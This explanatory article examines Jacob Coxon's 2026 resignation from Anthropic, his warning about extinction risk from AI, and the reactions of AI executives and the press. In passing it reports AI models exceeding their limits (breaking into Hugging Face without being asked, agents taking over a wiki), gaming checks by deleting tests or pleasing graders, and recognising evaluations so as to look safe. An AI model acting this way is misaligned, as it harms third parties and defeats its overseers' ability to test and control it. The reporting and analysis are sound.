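# Jacob Coxon's Warning of Human Extinction from AI and Sam Altman's Remarks of September 2026

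## What happened in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. He explained why in a thread of seven posts on the social network X. His central claim was that the people building AI, including his own colleagues, sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senior staff at Anthropic publicly agreed with him that night. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI. A week after the thread, Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, told a conference in San Francisco that "the world is right to be afraid", referring to AI companies gaining too much power.

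### The companies and the people

Altman co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this kind of AI to the general public in late 2022. At a G20 meeting of technology ministers in early September, he called himself and his colleagues "pragmatic centrists" (Allen, 2026, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*). He meant that they wanted to avoid both blind optimism and "doomerism", slang for expecting AI to end in disaster.

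Anthropic makes the Claude models. Amodei founded it in 2021 with other people who had left OpenAI, where he had been a top researcher, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter binds it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeated his long-standing reason for building a technology he considers dangerous. He argues that staying out would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian governments, so it is better to prove that a careful company can succeed commercially and thereby push rivals to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". Coxon's accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI were in practice racing each other, and that neither was acting responsibly, directly challenges this reasoning.

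A great deal of money was at stake. The morning after the thread, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that both companies were training stronger models and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Coxon was 27, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026). PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he had spent three years doing research at the two companies. At Anthropic he was on the pretraining team.

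### Four terms

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, and it gives the model most of its general ability. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Given "the capital of France is", a half-trained model might predict any noun, while a well-trained one assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris". To predict well across so much text, the model has to learn grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning. Later stages turn this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

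Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks a model to make a failing software test pass, an aligned model fixes the program, while a misaligned one may delete the test, which technically meets the request but defeats its purpose. That example does little harm, but misalignment becomes more worrying as systems become more capable. In the summer of 2026, without being asked to, OpenAI models under test reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

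Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs have been better than any human player for decades, but only at chess; a superintelligence would have a comparable lead in biology, law, software and persuasion at once. It would be much more capable than artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. In the first days of September, several people in the industry, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, said that AGI was arriving (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*), but none of them said that superintelligence had arrived.

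Some of the disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement has begun arises because people use the term in both a narrow and a wide sense. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) uses it to mean a hypothetical future AI's ability to improve its own capabilities automatically. Amodei uses it for something more gradual, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he says is starting to happen across the industry. For example, a model might write the code for an experiment comparing training methods and run it overnight. The best method is then used to train the model's successor, which is slightly better at designing such experiments.

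OpenAI's figure for the wide sense is that its AI agents did 3.1 workdays for each human workday, as *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 6 September. This ratio measures how much work the agents do but not how much faster the research goes, because an agent's workday may be worth far less than a good researcher's, or more on some tasks.

Coxon fears that if AI takes over more and more of the work of improving AI, superintelligence could arrive before anyone knows how to align it.

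### The order of events

Dates are American. By Coordinated Universal Time the thread went up on 9 September, and some accounts date it that way.

- 2 September: Altman told Axios, at the G20 meeting in North Carolina, that AI companies were "sailing in unknown waters" and that safety work would probably set their pace from then on.
- By 3 September: Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published a memo predicting AI agents that no human owns or can switch off.
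- 3 September: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model it presented as a generational leap toward AGI.
- 6 September: OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination; the same day OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".
- 8 September: OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, stronger than Astra, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.
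- 8 September: Coxon resigned and posted the thread.
- Night of 8 September: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, who leads its research on supervising very capable AI, backed him on X.
- 12 September: Amodei's essay appeared, with a plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities; PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) covered it that afternoon.
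- 13 September: Amodei gave an interview to CNN, and told viewers of "Sunday Morning", in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), "We need to slow down."
- 14 September: Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, reported a post on X in which Altman named two dangers, humans losing control of AI and a few humans gaining too much power through it.
- 15 September: Altman spoke with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, at that company's Dreamforce conference; earlier in the day Amodei and Huang had disagreed there about AI safety, according to Constantin (2026), in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*.

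Coxon's thread reached far more people than anything else on this list, but it came in the middle of the affair. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, pointed out the next morning that OpenAI's leaders had been issuing their own warnings for days. Pachocki's was the most specific, and a considerable admission from the person in charge of research at OpenAI. Two days before Coxon resigned, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

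The list also shows why the warnings came when they did. Within six days, OpenAI released its strongest public model, reported that AI was doing a good part of its research, and announced a mathematical proof that people had sought for generations. Amodei said he changed his mind because of the recent Hugging Face break-in and the acceleration of AI progress since the summer. Altman similarly told Benioff that people had discussed the risks for some time, but the models had advanced further and faster than expected.

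### Warnings before 2026

Heads of AI companies had publicly taken the risk of extinction seriously three years before Coxon's warning. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make preventing extinction from AI a priority, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and hundreds of researchers.

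The statement was easy to sign, though, because it contained no probability, no date and no request that anyone stop what they were doing. Coxon gave a deadline for the danger and suggested that avoiding it might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Other warnings came in the same months. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and began to speak publicly about the danger. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this episode with Coxon's. Pachocki's essay opens with his memory of a night in mid-2023, after the first results that convinced him the training of reasoning models would scale. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, wondering how to alert people to what was coming. In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his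 own work on AI's risks to 2016.

The main change by September 2026 was a greater willingness to slow down. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause of at least six months in training the largest models, but the companies carried on. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, so in his view researchers would have had little to study during the pause. He argues that current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and that an extra year or two could therefore reduce the danger considerably. A critic might answer that a company with a commercial lead to protect will always put off slowing down, but by September 2026 Amodei was saying that the time had come to do it.

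### Three questions

Much of the argument that followed did not separate three questions: what people inside the companies believe, whether they are right, and what anyone should do about it.

Coxon's most quoted claim is about what his colleagues believe, so testimony can support or undermine it. Hubinger supported it by estimating a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. The usual rejoinder, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite favorable regulation, is also about belief, since it implies that the fear is insincere. VandeHei and Allen doubted this. They had been talking for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded more and more frightened.

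Insiders can be sincere and still be wrong about whether AI is likely to kill everyone. The risk depends on how fast capabilities grow, whether alignment methods keep up, and what a misaligned system could do. Insiders have some advantage in judging this because they see models before the public does. But VandeHei and Allen, who took the warnings seriously, called them "impossible to validate or appraise" in the form in which they appeared. They also said that nobody was describing an imminent threat. The warnings concerned what might happen once AI could improve itself.

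People who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about what to do. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban. Amodei, who also thinks the risk is serious, wants companies to go more slowly without halting training. On the day of the thread, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out any pause, arguing that China would not join one. Someone could agree with Coxon about the risk and still side with Bessent if they expected a one-sided pause to give the lead to a less careful developer. Someone who put the risk at 1%, far below Hubinger's figure, might still think that reducing it was worth a year's delay.

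## What did Jacob Coxon say?

Coxon wrote that the people who build AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He did not predict that it would, and he did not estimate the probability. Most of the thread is about why Anthropic and OpenAI keep building AI despite that belief, and whether private companies should be making that decision.

### The seven posts

CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes from every one of Coxon's posts and reproduces more of their text than any other press report. Other outlets that quoted the same lines gave the same wording.

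Coxon began by announcing his resignation and accusing the two companies where he had worked. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His charge covers only those two companies, but Huamani (2026), writing for the Associated Press, extended it to Anthropic "and its competitors", which would include Google and several others.

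In the second post, Coxon predicted that there would soon be "superhuman systems" that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". This is the plainest forecast in the thread, though it has no date beyond "soon". He added that everyone had witnessed the progress in each of these areas. That was fair for hacking, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer. For research, he could have pointed to the proof of a Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI announced the same day. Progress in acquiring power and resources is harder to show. The nearest case in TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) is the takeover of an obscure German wiki by OpenAI agents. These examples fall short of "anything" or "overnight", but Coxon was writing about systems that did not exist yet.

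Coxon became famous for a sentence in the third post, which said that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. He said that, if anything, many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people "express fear privately".

He ended that post with his own claim that "no other human activity poses this level of danger." Gizmodo's *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All* objected that a country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal was at war and that people were still emitting greenhouse gases. Who is right depends on what "danger" means. If it means the chance of killing everyone, nuclear war may rank lower than its likelihood would suggest, because some people would probably survive it. If it means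 expected deaths over the next few years, the comparison requires a probability for AI, which Coxon didn't give.

Coxon then discussed why people who believe this keep building AI. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understand the stakes well, he wrote, but "they are locked in a race to get there first". By his account, they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves despite the risk. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) called this "Anthropic's founding argument, stated by someone leaving because of it".

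The fourth post is in some tension with the famous sentence. If many people at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes, the people building AI may not generally believe it could kill everyone. Perhaps Coxon meant that most of them would say it could if asked, but that the thought does not affect how they work. Or perhaps he mainly had senior people in mind. Marks, Coxon's colleague at Anthropic, replied that more senior employees are generally more concerned, which fits the second reading. Fortune (2026) hid the problem by leaving out "many" and attributing the failure to OpenAI's staff as a whole.

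The fifth post is about who should decide. Coxon called accepting the race and entering the "endgame" a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Slack is an office chat program, and the endgame here is the final stretch before superintelligence. He added that trying to "speedrun alignment" should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Speedrunning is playing a video game as fast as possible, so to speedrun alignment would be to try to solve it in whatever time the race leaves.

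This puts the burden of proof on the companies. Someone at Anthropic could reply that stepping aside also requires confidence that a less careful developer will not get there first.

Coxon partly answers that in the sixth post. "Warning shots like the Hugging Face attack", he wrote, had "made pacing agreements between U.S. labs more viable". A warning shot is an incident that does limited harm but gives people an idea of what a worse one would be like. A pacing agreement is a deal between companies to limit how quickly they make their models more capable. Coxon saw such agreements as an alternative to racing.

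But an agreement among American companies would not bind anyone else, and Coxon did not feel that the world was "on track to prevent a global race". Preventing one, he wrote, "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He gave the ban as an example of what might be needed. CTech presents it as a way to stop a global race, and TechSpot as a way to prevent a catastrophe. CTech's narrower reading fits the surrounding lines better.

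A separate Fortune article (2026) criticized the thread as one more doomsday post that left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". This is a little unfair, since the sixth post does offer suggestions, though they fall well short of a plan.

In his last post, Coxon asked other AI researchers whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A high score does not show why the model behaved as it did. The model can score well by learning to please its graders instead of learning to do the job, and if it is much more intelligent than the people checking it, they may not be able to tell which it has learned. Coxon then asked the researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway",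 or "call for different conditions".

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) described this as a call on other staff to rethink their work. He was asking them to speak up, which people can do without resigning. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, an otherwise sympathetic blog post, raised the possibility that Coxon would have done more good by staying to help Anthropic. One reply is that he did not think Anthropic's staff needed convincing, because by his account they already understood the danger and were building AI anyway.

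### Four claims

People who argued about the thread were often arguing about different parts of it. It contains at least four claims:

- (a) The people building AI believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
- (b) They are right to fear this.
- (c) Anthropic and OpenAI are acting irresponsibly.
- (d) Preventing the worst may take a slowdown, or even a temporary ban on making models more capable.

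The famous sentence contains only claim (a). It would be true even if AI turned out to be harmless, as long as its builders sincerely feared it wouldn't.

The word "could" also leaves open how likely Coxon's colleagues think extinction is. An engineer who thinks a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year and one who thinks it has a 50% chance can both say that it could fail, but they would disagree about whether to evacuate the valley. Coxon's sentence is consistent with all his colleagues thinking that humanity will probably be fine. The figure of more than 10% came from Hubinger and covers a longer period than Coxon's sentence.

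On (a), Coxon is a witness who worked among these people and reported what he heard. But the conversations were private and he named nobody, so outsiders could not check his account until his colleagues began to reply.

He plainly believes (b) as well. The phrase "gambling with our lives" implies that lives are at risk, and the line about no other human activity is about the danger itself. But the thread contains little argument for (b). The main support is the second post's list of coming abilities and the seventh post's worry about training a mind that nobody understands. To conclude that everyone would die, the reader has to add that such a system would have goals that conflict with human survival and that people would fail to stop it.

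Claims (b) and (d) could both be true even if (c) is false. If Anthropic is right that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead, building a dangerous technology could be responsible. Both companies could also be behaving as well as any company can with a rival close behind and still be moving too fast, in which case an agreement or a law that slowed everyone down at once might be the only remedy. Amodei seems to hold something like this view, since he wants to slow down without conceding that Anthropic has been irresponsible.

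### How the press changed the sentence

Most headline writers kept the word "could" but usually changed whose belief it was. VandeHei and Allen quoted the third post accurately, but in their opening line they described three Anthropic researchers as "warning it could destroy humans this decade". Welch (2026) made much the same change in the headline, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, but correctly attributed the belief to the people building AI in the article's first sentence. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* presented the thread as a prediction, calling it a "loud prophecy of doom".

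The most altered version is in TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), which says Coxon "posted that, without regulation, he believes" AI could kill us all by the end of the decade. TMZ attributes the belief to Coxon himself and adds a condition that is not in his sentence. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, also added a condition, that AI could become extremely dangerous "if developers fail to solve fundamental safety problems", but this one reflects the concern in Coxon's last post. TMZ's condition makes it sound as though Coxon had said that regulation would remove the danger, which he had not.

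Reports also differed on the deadline. Chat GPT Is Eating the World put "human extinction by 2030" in its headline, and its author explained that this was a personal reading of Coxon's phrase, "the end of the decade". Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* gives "before 2030". Depending on whether the decade ends with 2029 or 2030, Coxon's phrase leaves a little over three years or a little over four, a large difference in so short a period.

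TechSpot seems to have confused Coxon with Marks. It reports Coxon as saying that senior employees were more worried and that extinction might be only years away, but both points appear in Marks's reply.

Coxon does think AI is dangerous, so it is fair to say that he warned about it. But the rewritten versions made it easy to dismiss him as one more person predicting the end of the world, when he had actually written something his colleagues could confirm or deny.

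### What he added in interviews

Coxon also talked to several news organizations around the time of the thread and in the days that followed. In these interviews he spoke more for himself.

Coxon came closest to making a dated forecast of his own when he spoke to the Wall Street Journal. According to Crowdfund Insider, he told the paper that some of the most aggressive timelines already looked plausible, and that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027. That is earlier than the date in his thread, but it refers to losing control of AI systems, which people could survive and might conceivably reverse. Crowdfund Insider was paraphrasing, so the exact degree of hedging may not be Coxon's. He also told the Journal that people inside the labs now commonly use the words "crunch time" and "endgame", which suggests that he borrowed the vocabulary of his fifth post from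 his colleagues.

On CNN the day after the thread, Coxon told Anderson Cooper that AI as it stands is not a threat to civilization. TMZ reports that he was frightened by how fast it was improving itself. This is consistent with the thread, which places all the frightening abilities in the future, though the headlines alone might have suggested otherwise.

Coxon's tone varied. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview published that same day, he told Mills (2026) that "the word doom is kind of silly". Soon afterwards, in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he compared AI development to "Terminator".

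The most informative thing Coxon told Mills was that models that know when someone is testing them used to be science fiction and are now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This observation comes from his own work and bears directly on (b). Companies judge whether a model is safe largely by putting it in a situation where it could misbehave and seeing what it does. If the model recognizes the situation as a test, its good behavior is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Coxon's remark suggests one reason the people running the tests might be uneasy about good results, though it does not show that any model was hiding bad intentions.

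He gave more detail on (a) in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). He said that wherever one works in the company, a conversation about the big risks comes up "probably around a couple of times a week", and more often in recent months. He also said that people do not have time to think about the risks constantly. This is less dramatic than the third post might suggest, but it is plausible. It need not mean that employees doubt the risks, since people with a worrying diagnosis also spend most of the week on other things.

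ABC News also asked him about Amodei's essay, which had come out the day before. Coxon said it was "great" and "a substantial step towards what I was talking about", which he described as "some sort of slowdown between the people building the different AIs". paddo had compared the essay with the thread and concluded that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and "prescribed the opposite", because Amodei wants training to continue. Coxon evidently disagreed. Perhaps he was being tactful, or was glad to get half of what he wanted. But his answer helps to interpret (d), because it suggests that he mainly wanted the companies to slow down together and saw the ban as something that might be needed if this failed.

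When Cooper asked whether the companies' own calls for new policy were "lip service", Coxon replied that they were "begging to be regulated". This seems generous, since he had just accused them of gambling with people's lives. It makes sense if he thinks the companies would like to slow down but are afraid to do it alone, because they would then want a rule that applies to their rivals as well.

### Had he seen Anthropic act irresponsibly?

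In the same Axios interview, Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This is the statement hardest to reconcile with his thread, where he had written the day before, in the present tense, that neither company is acting responsibly. He told Mills he was worried about the future, and said that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process".

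If acting irresponsibly means cutting corners, such as releasing a model before its safety tests are finished, then the two statements conflict, at least about Anthropic. Mills reports no similar statement about OpenAI, where Coxon had worked for much longer. Anthropic could also have cut corners without Coxon seeing it, particularly since his job was pretraining.

In his fourth and fifth posts, Coxon objects that the companies have accepted, on their own authority, a race towards something that nobody knows how to control. This complaint would stand even if nobody had skipped a test. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, read him this way from the start, as saying that the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure it was under, rather than fake. CTech reports that, after some months at Anthropic, he concluded that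 no company could at present be trusted to build AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks.

This reading makes the thread and the interview consistent, and it is the more natural reading of the thread as a whole. It also makes (c) a judgment about strategy. Mills's headline calls Coxon a "whistleblower", which usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, but Coxon exposed none at Anthropic. The company says openly that it is building a dangerous technology and explains why. Coxon knew that reasoning as an insider and found it inadequate. An outsider who has read Amodei's essays can make the same judgment or the opposite one.

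Anthropic's public response addressed the other kind of irresponsibility. In a statement to CBS, which paddo quotes, the company pointed to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That may well be true, and it would be a good answer to a charge of sloppiness. But even the strongest safeguards could be too weak for superintelligence, and having them does not show that the company should be in the race.

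A better answer would be the one Coxon attributed to Anthropic, that somebody worse would otherwise get there first. He had doubts about this too, and told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped people justify pushing ahead. Dropping out could make things worse if Anthropic's staff are right about their rivals, but if they are exaggerating, they are taking an enormous risk to guard against a smaller one and giving OpenAI a reason to hurry as well. Much of the case for (c) depends on which is true, and in Mills's account Coxon offered no way to tell a reasonable fear of China from an excessive one.

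## Who is Coxon, and what could he know?

Coxon spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, helping to build the kind of model he now warns about. He saw up close how fast AI was improving and heard what his colleagues said about it. He probably learned less about whether the companies' safety methods work, and even less about what their executives and boards were deciding.

### From mathematics to OpenAI

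The fullest account of Coxon's earlier life comes from a critic, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI and helped popularize the term. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) reports that Coxon won a silver medal for the UK at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, then studied mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, and worked for a while as a biostatistician. Goertzel objects to Coxon's ideology but not to his technical work. He wrote that if he needed people for pretraining, he would probably hire Coxon if Coxon weren't a "doomer".

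Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, according to a Business Insider report that Gizmodo summarizes. He moved to Anthropic in 2026.

### How long was he at Anthropic?

Reports of how long Coxon worked at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. Coxon himself gave the longer figure to Mills, of Axios, the day after he resigned. It would put his arrival in early May. TechSpot dates his arrival to July, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer put his time there at six weeks, which would mean he arrived in the last days of July. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* gives only "earlier this year", which fits any of these dates.

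Coxon's figure of four months is probably the most accurate. He knows when he started, and the figure fits his statement to Mills that he left two months before his shares would have vested under a six-month rule. If he had started in late July, he would have left more than four months before vesting. Both statements come from Coxon, so their agreement shows only that he was consistent. All the accounts could be right if he signed a contract in May and began work in July, but that is a guess.

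The difference between four months and six weeks matters most for what he said about Anthropic's staff. He told ABC News that a conversation about the big risks came up a couple of times a week, which would mean about 35 conversations in four months but only a dozen in six weeks. Thirty-five are enough for a fair impression of a team, if not of a whole company, but a dozen give little basis for one. His harsher judgment, that many people at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes, is better grounded because it rests on years of experience.

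### What a pretraining researcher sees

Pretraining a large model is extremely expensive, so researchers first train a series of small models, measure how well each one predicts text, and draw a curve through the results to estimate how well a much larger model would do. People on a pretraining team therefore have a rough idea of how good the next model will be before it exists. They are also among the first to try it, and would be among the first to know if progress were stalling.

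When Coxon wrote that superhuman systems were coming soon, he was better placed to judge than most people with an opinion on the subject. But scaling curves forecast how well a model will predict text, not which practical abilities will come with the improvement, or when. Concluding that better prediction will lead to a system that can "hack anything" takes a further judgment, and pretraining researchers have no special method for making it.

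Coxon would also have known how much of his own team's work AI agents were doing, which is direct evidence about recursive self-improvement in the wide sense. It could be more informative than a company-wide ratio like OpenAI's 3.1 workdays, because a researcher can tell whether the agents' work was good.

Coxon would have seen less of the alignment work, much of which happens after pretraining, when other teams teach the model to follow instructions, test it for deception and build systems to monitor it. He could read what those teams wrote and talk to the people on them. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who reads it every day might see a model work out that it is being tested, as Coxon told Mills they do. The people who run the tests, and Hubinger as Anthropic's head of alignment science, could say far better than Coxon how often this happens and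 whether models behave worse when they think nobody is checking.

A researcher a few months into a job is also unlikely to be present when a company decides whether to release a model or what to offer the government. This weakens the thread less than it might, because Coxon's account of why Anthropic stays in the race matches what Dario Amodei has published. Coxon's likely lack of access matters more for his claim about executives who tone down their fears for the press. Over three years at two companies, he may well have heard some of them admit to being afraid, but readers have only his word that there were "many".

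A pretraining researcher is in one respect a better witness than an alignment researcher. People often go into alignment because they already worry about AI, so their fear is unsurprising. Pretraining researchers work on making models more capable, and if they are frightened too, the fear is more widespread than one would guess from the safety teams alone. This argument assumes that Coxon heard from a fair sample of his colleagues, which his critics have given some reason to doubt.

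### What he gave up and what he kept

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, only after a set time in the job. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

Coxon's resignation is a good answer to the suspicion that his warning was an advertisement for Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he would probably have made a lot of money by staying two more months. Mills contrasts him with other researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. People rarely give up that much for an opinion they don't hold, so his sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere. It is very little evidence about whether AI will kill anyone, because people sometimes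 make such sacrifices for opinions that are wrong.

He still has equity in OpenAI, which his statement to Mills doesn't cover. The shares more likely gave him a reason to keep quiet than a reason to post the thread. He did talk up the power of AI and accuse OpenAI's main rival of gambling with people's lives, and both might help OpenAI's share price. But he also accused OpenAI of the same gamble, was ruder about its staff than about Anthropic's, and raised the possibility of a ban that would stop OpenAI from building anything better than it already had. How strong a reason he had to keep quiet depends on how many shares he has, which Mills does not report.

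Coxon could also benefit from his warning in ways unrelated to shares. In an interview with Wired that Gizmodo summarizes, he spoke admiringly of "AI 2027", a fictional scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong, and said he might produce similar independent commentary. He might also work for an auditing agency or a regulator if AI does not get out of control. Gizmodo observed that he had more choices than the week before, which is surely true. But frontier companies pay pretraining researchers extremely well, so leaving for a job in auditing would make little sense as a career move.

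### Was the resignation a planned campaign?

No one disputes that Coxon's warning involved some planning. Gizmodo pointed out that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview before he posted anything, and the paper's story reportedly appeared minutes before his thread. Crowdfund Insider also credits the Journal with reporting his comments first. The accusation is that the planning went much further, and that Coxon was a long-standing believer whom an organized movement helped to stage the whole thing.

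Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Longtermists, one wing of the movement, believe that most of what matters lies in the far future, so they give great weight to preventing human extinction. Many of them consider AI the most likely cause of extinction.

Goertzel at first took the resignation more or less at face value, but changed his mind after his son Zar looked into Coxon's past. In 2021, before he had worked at any AI company, Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London institution that describes itself as a "college of political technology" and has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, a year before he was working at OpenAI, Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship program of the Good Ventures Foundation, according to the Capital Research Center, which studies the finances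 of American non-profits. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, run the foundation and are the largest funders of effective altruism.

Goertzel links this history to the advice of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organization that for years encouraged talented young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. He concludes that Coxon entered the industry with his mind already made up and deliberately timed his departure.

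The evidence for the ties is reasonable but incomplete. Goertzel is confident that the scholarship program existed, but he himself calls the exact sum "online gossip" because the records naming individual recipients no longer seem to be public. The fellowship and the scholarship make it likely that Coxon was interested in these ideas before he trained a large model. They don't show that anyone sent him to OpenAI or told him when to resign. As evidence for that, Goertzel offers only general careers advice and a sense that the timing was too good to be a coincidence. Goertzel also notes that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which would make him an odd sponsor for an attack on the company.

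A more specific allegation came nine days after Goertzel's post. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, copied a summary of a report by the technology publication Pirate Wires. Unnamed sources had told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source, said to have direct knowledge, added that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of halting AI development, to coincide with Coxon going public.

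According to the same summary, Coxon had previously denied working with any third-party organization. If DEY. began helping him only after journalists inundated him with requests, his denial may have been true when he made it. If the firm booked Soares ahead of time, somebody there knew about the thread in advance, and the denial looks doubtful. This would be more damaging than anything in Goertzel's chronology. There is nothing wrong with hiring a publicist, but readers of the thread have to trust Coxon's account of private conversations, and a false statement about who was helping him would be a reason to trust it less. The public evidence so far is the word of anonymous sources.

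By late October the charge extended well beyond Coxon. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a Stanford Review investigation (Wang, 2026), alleged that effective altruists had used a network of political action committees, philanthropic bodies, research non-profits and advocacy groups in a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. By then the Trump administration had also attacked effective altruism for promoting "doom". Critics quoted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) called this attack a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

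Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show that Coxon is wrong about the danger. An engineer who thought a bridge was about to collapse would be sensible to call a newspaper before posting about it, and having friends who agreed wouldn't make the engineer wrong. Goertzel more or less grants this. He thinks Coxon's fear is "heartfelt" and sees nothing wrong with already having strong views when joining a company. His complaint is that Coxon let people believe a different story, about a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified.

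Journalists supplied much of that story. Open Magazine, for instance, asked what could make someone who had spent years teaching AI systems conclude that the race was moving too fast. If three years inside the companies had turned Coxon from a skeptic into a believer, that would suggest he had seen something alarming there. His alarm on leaving is weaker evidence of this if he was already alarmed when he arrived. A worried person may also seek out worried colleagues and overestimate how many there are.

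The charge would be most damaging if it extended to the people who backed Coxon. Hubinger's public agreement counts for a lot because he appeared to be responding independently. If the two men had arranged it beforehand, it would count for less, although Hubinger would still be stating a belief about human extinction under his own name while working for Anthropic. A scholarship Coxon received in 2022 is not evidence that they did.

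### Should he have produced documents?

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) made the simpler objection that Coxon offered no proof. Coxon did not identify a project that someone could shut down, publish emails or screenshots, or name anyone who should step down. Nor did he describe any occasion when leaders realized the technology was slipping out of their control and carried on regardless. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and wanted "actual proof and receipts" of specific negligence.

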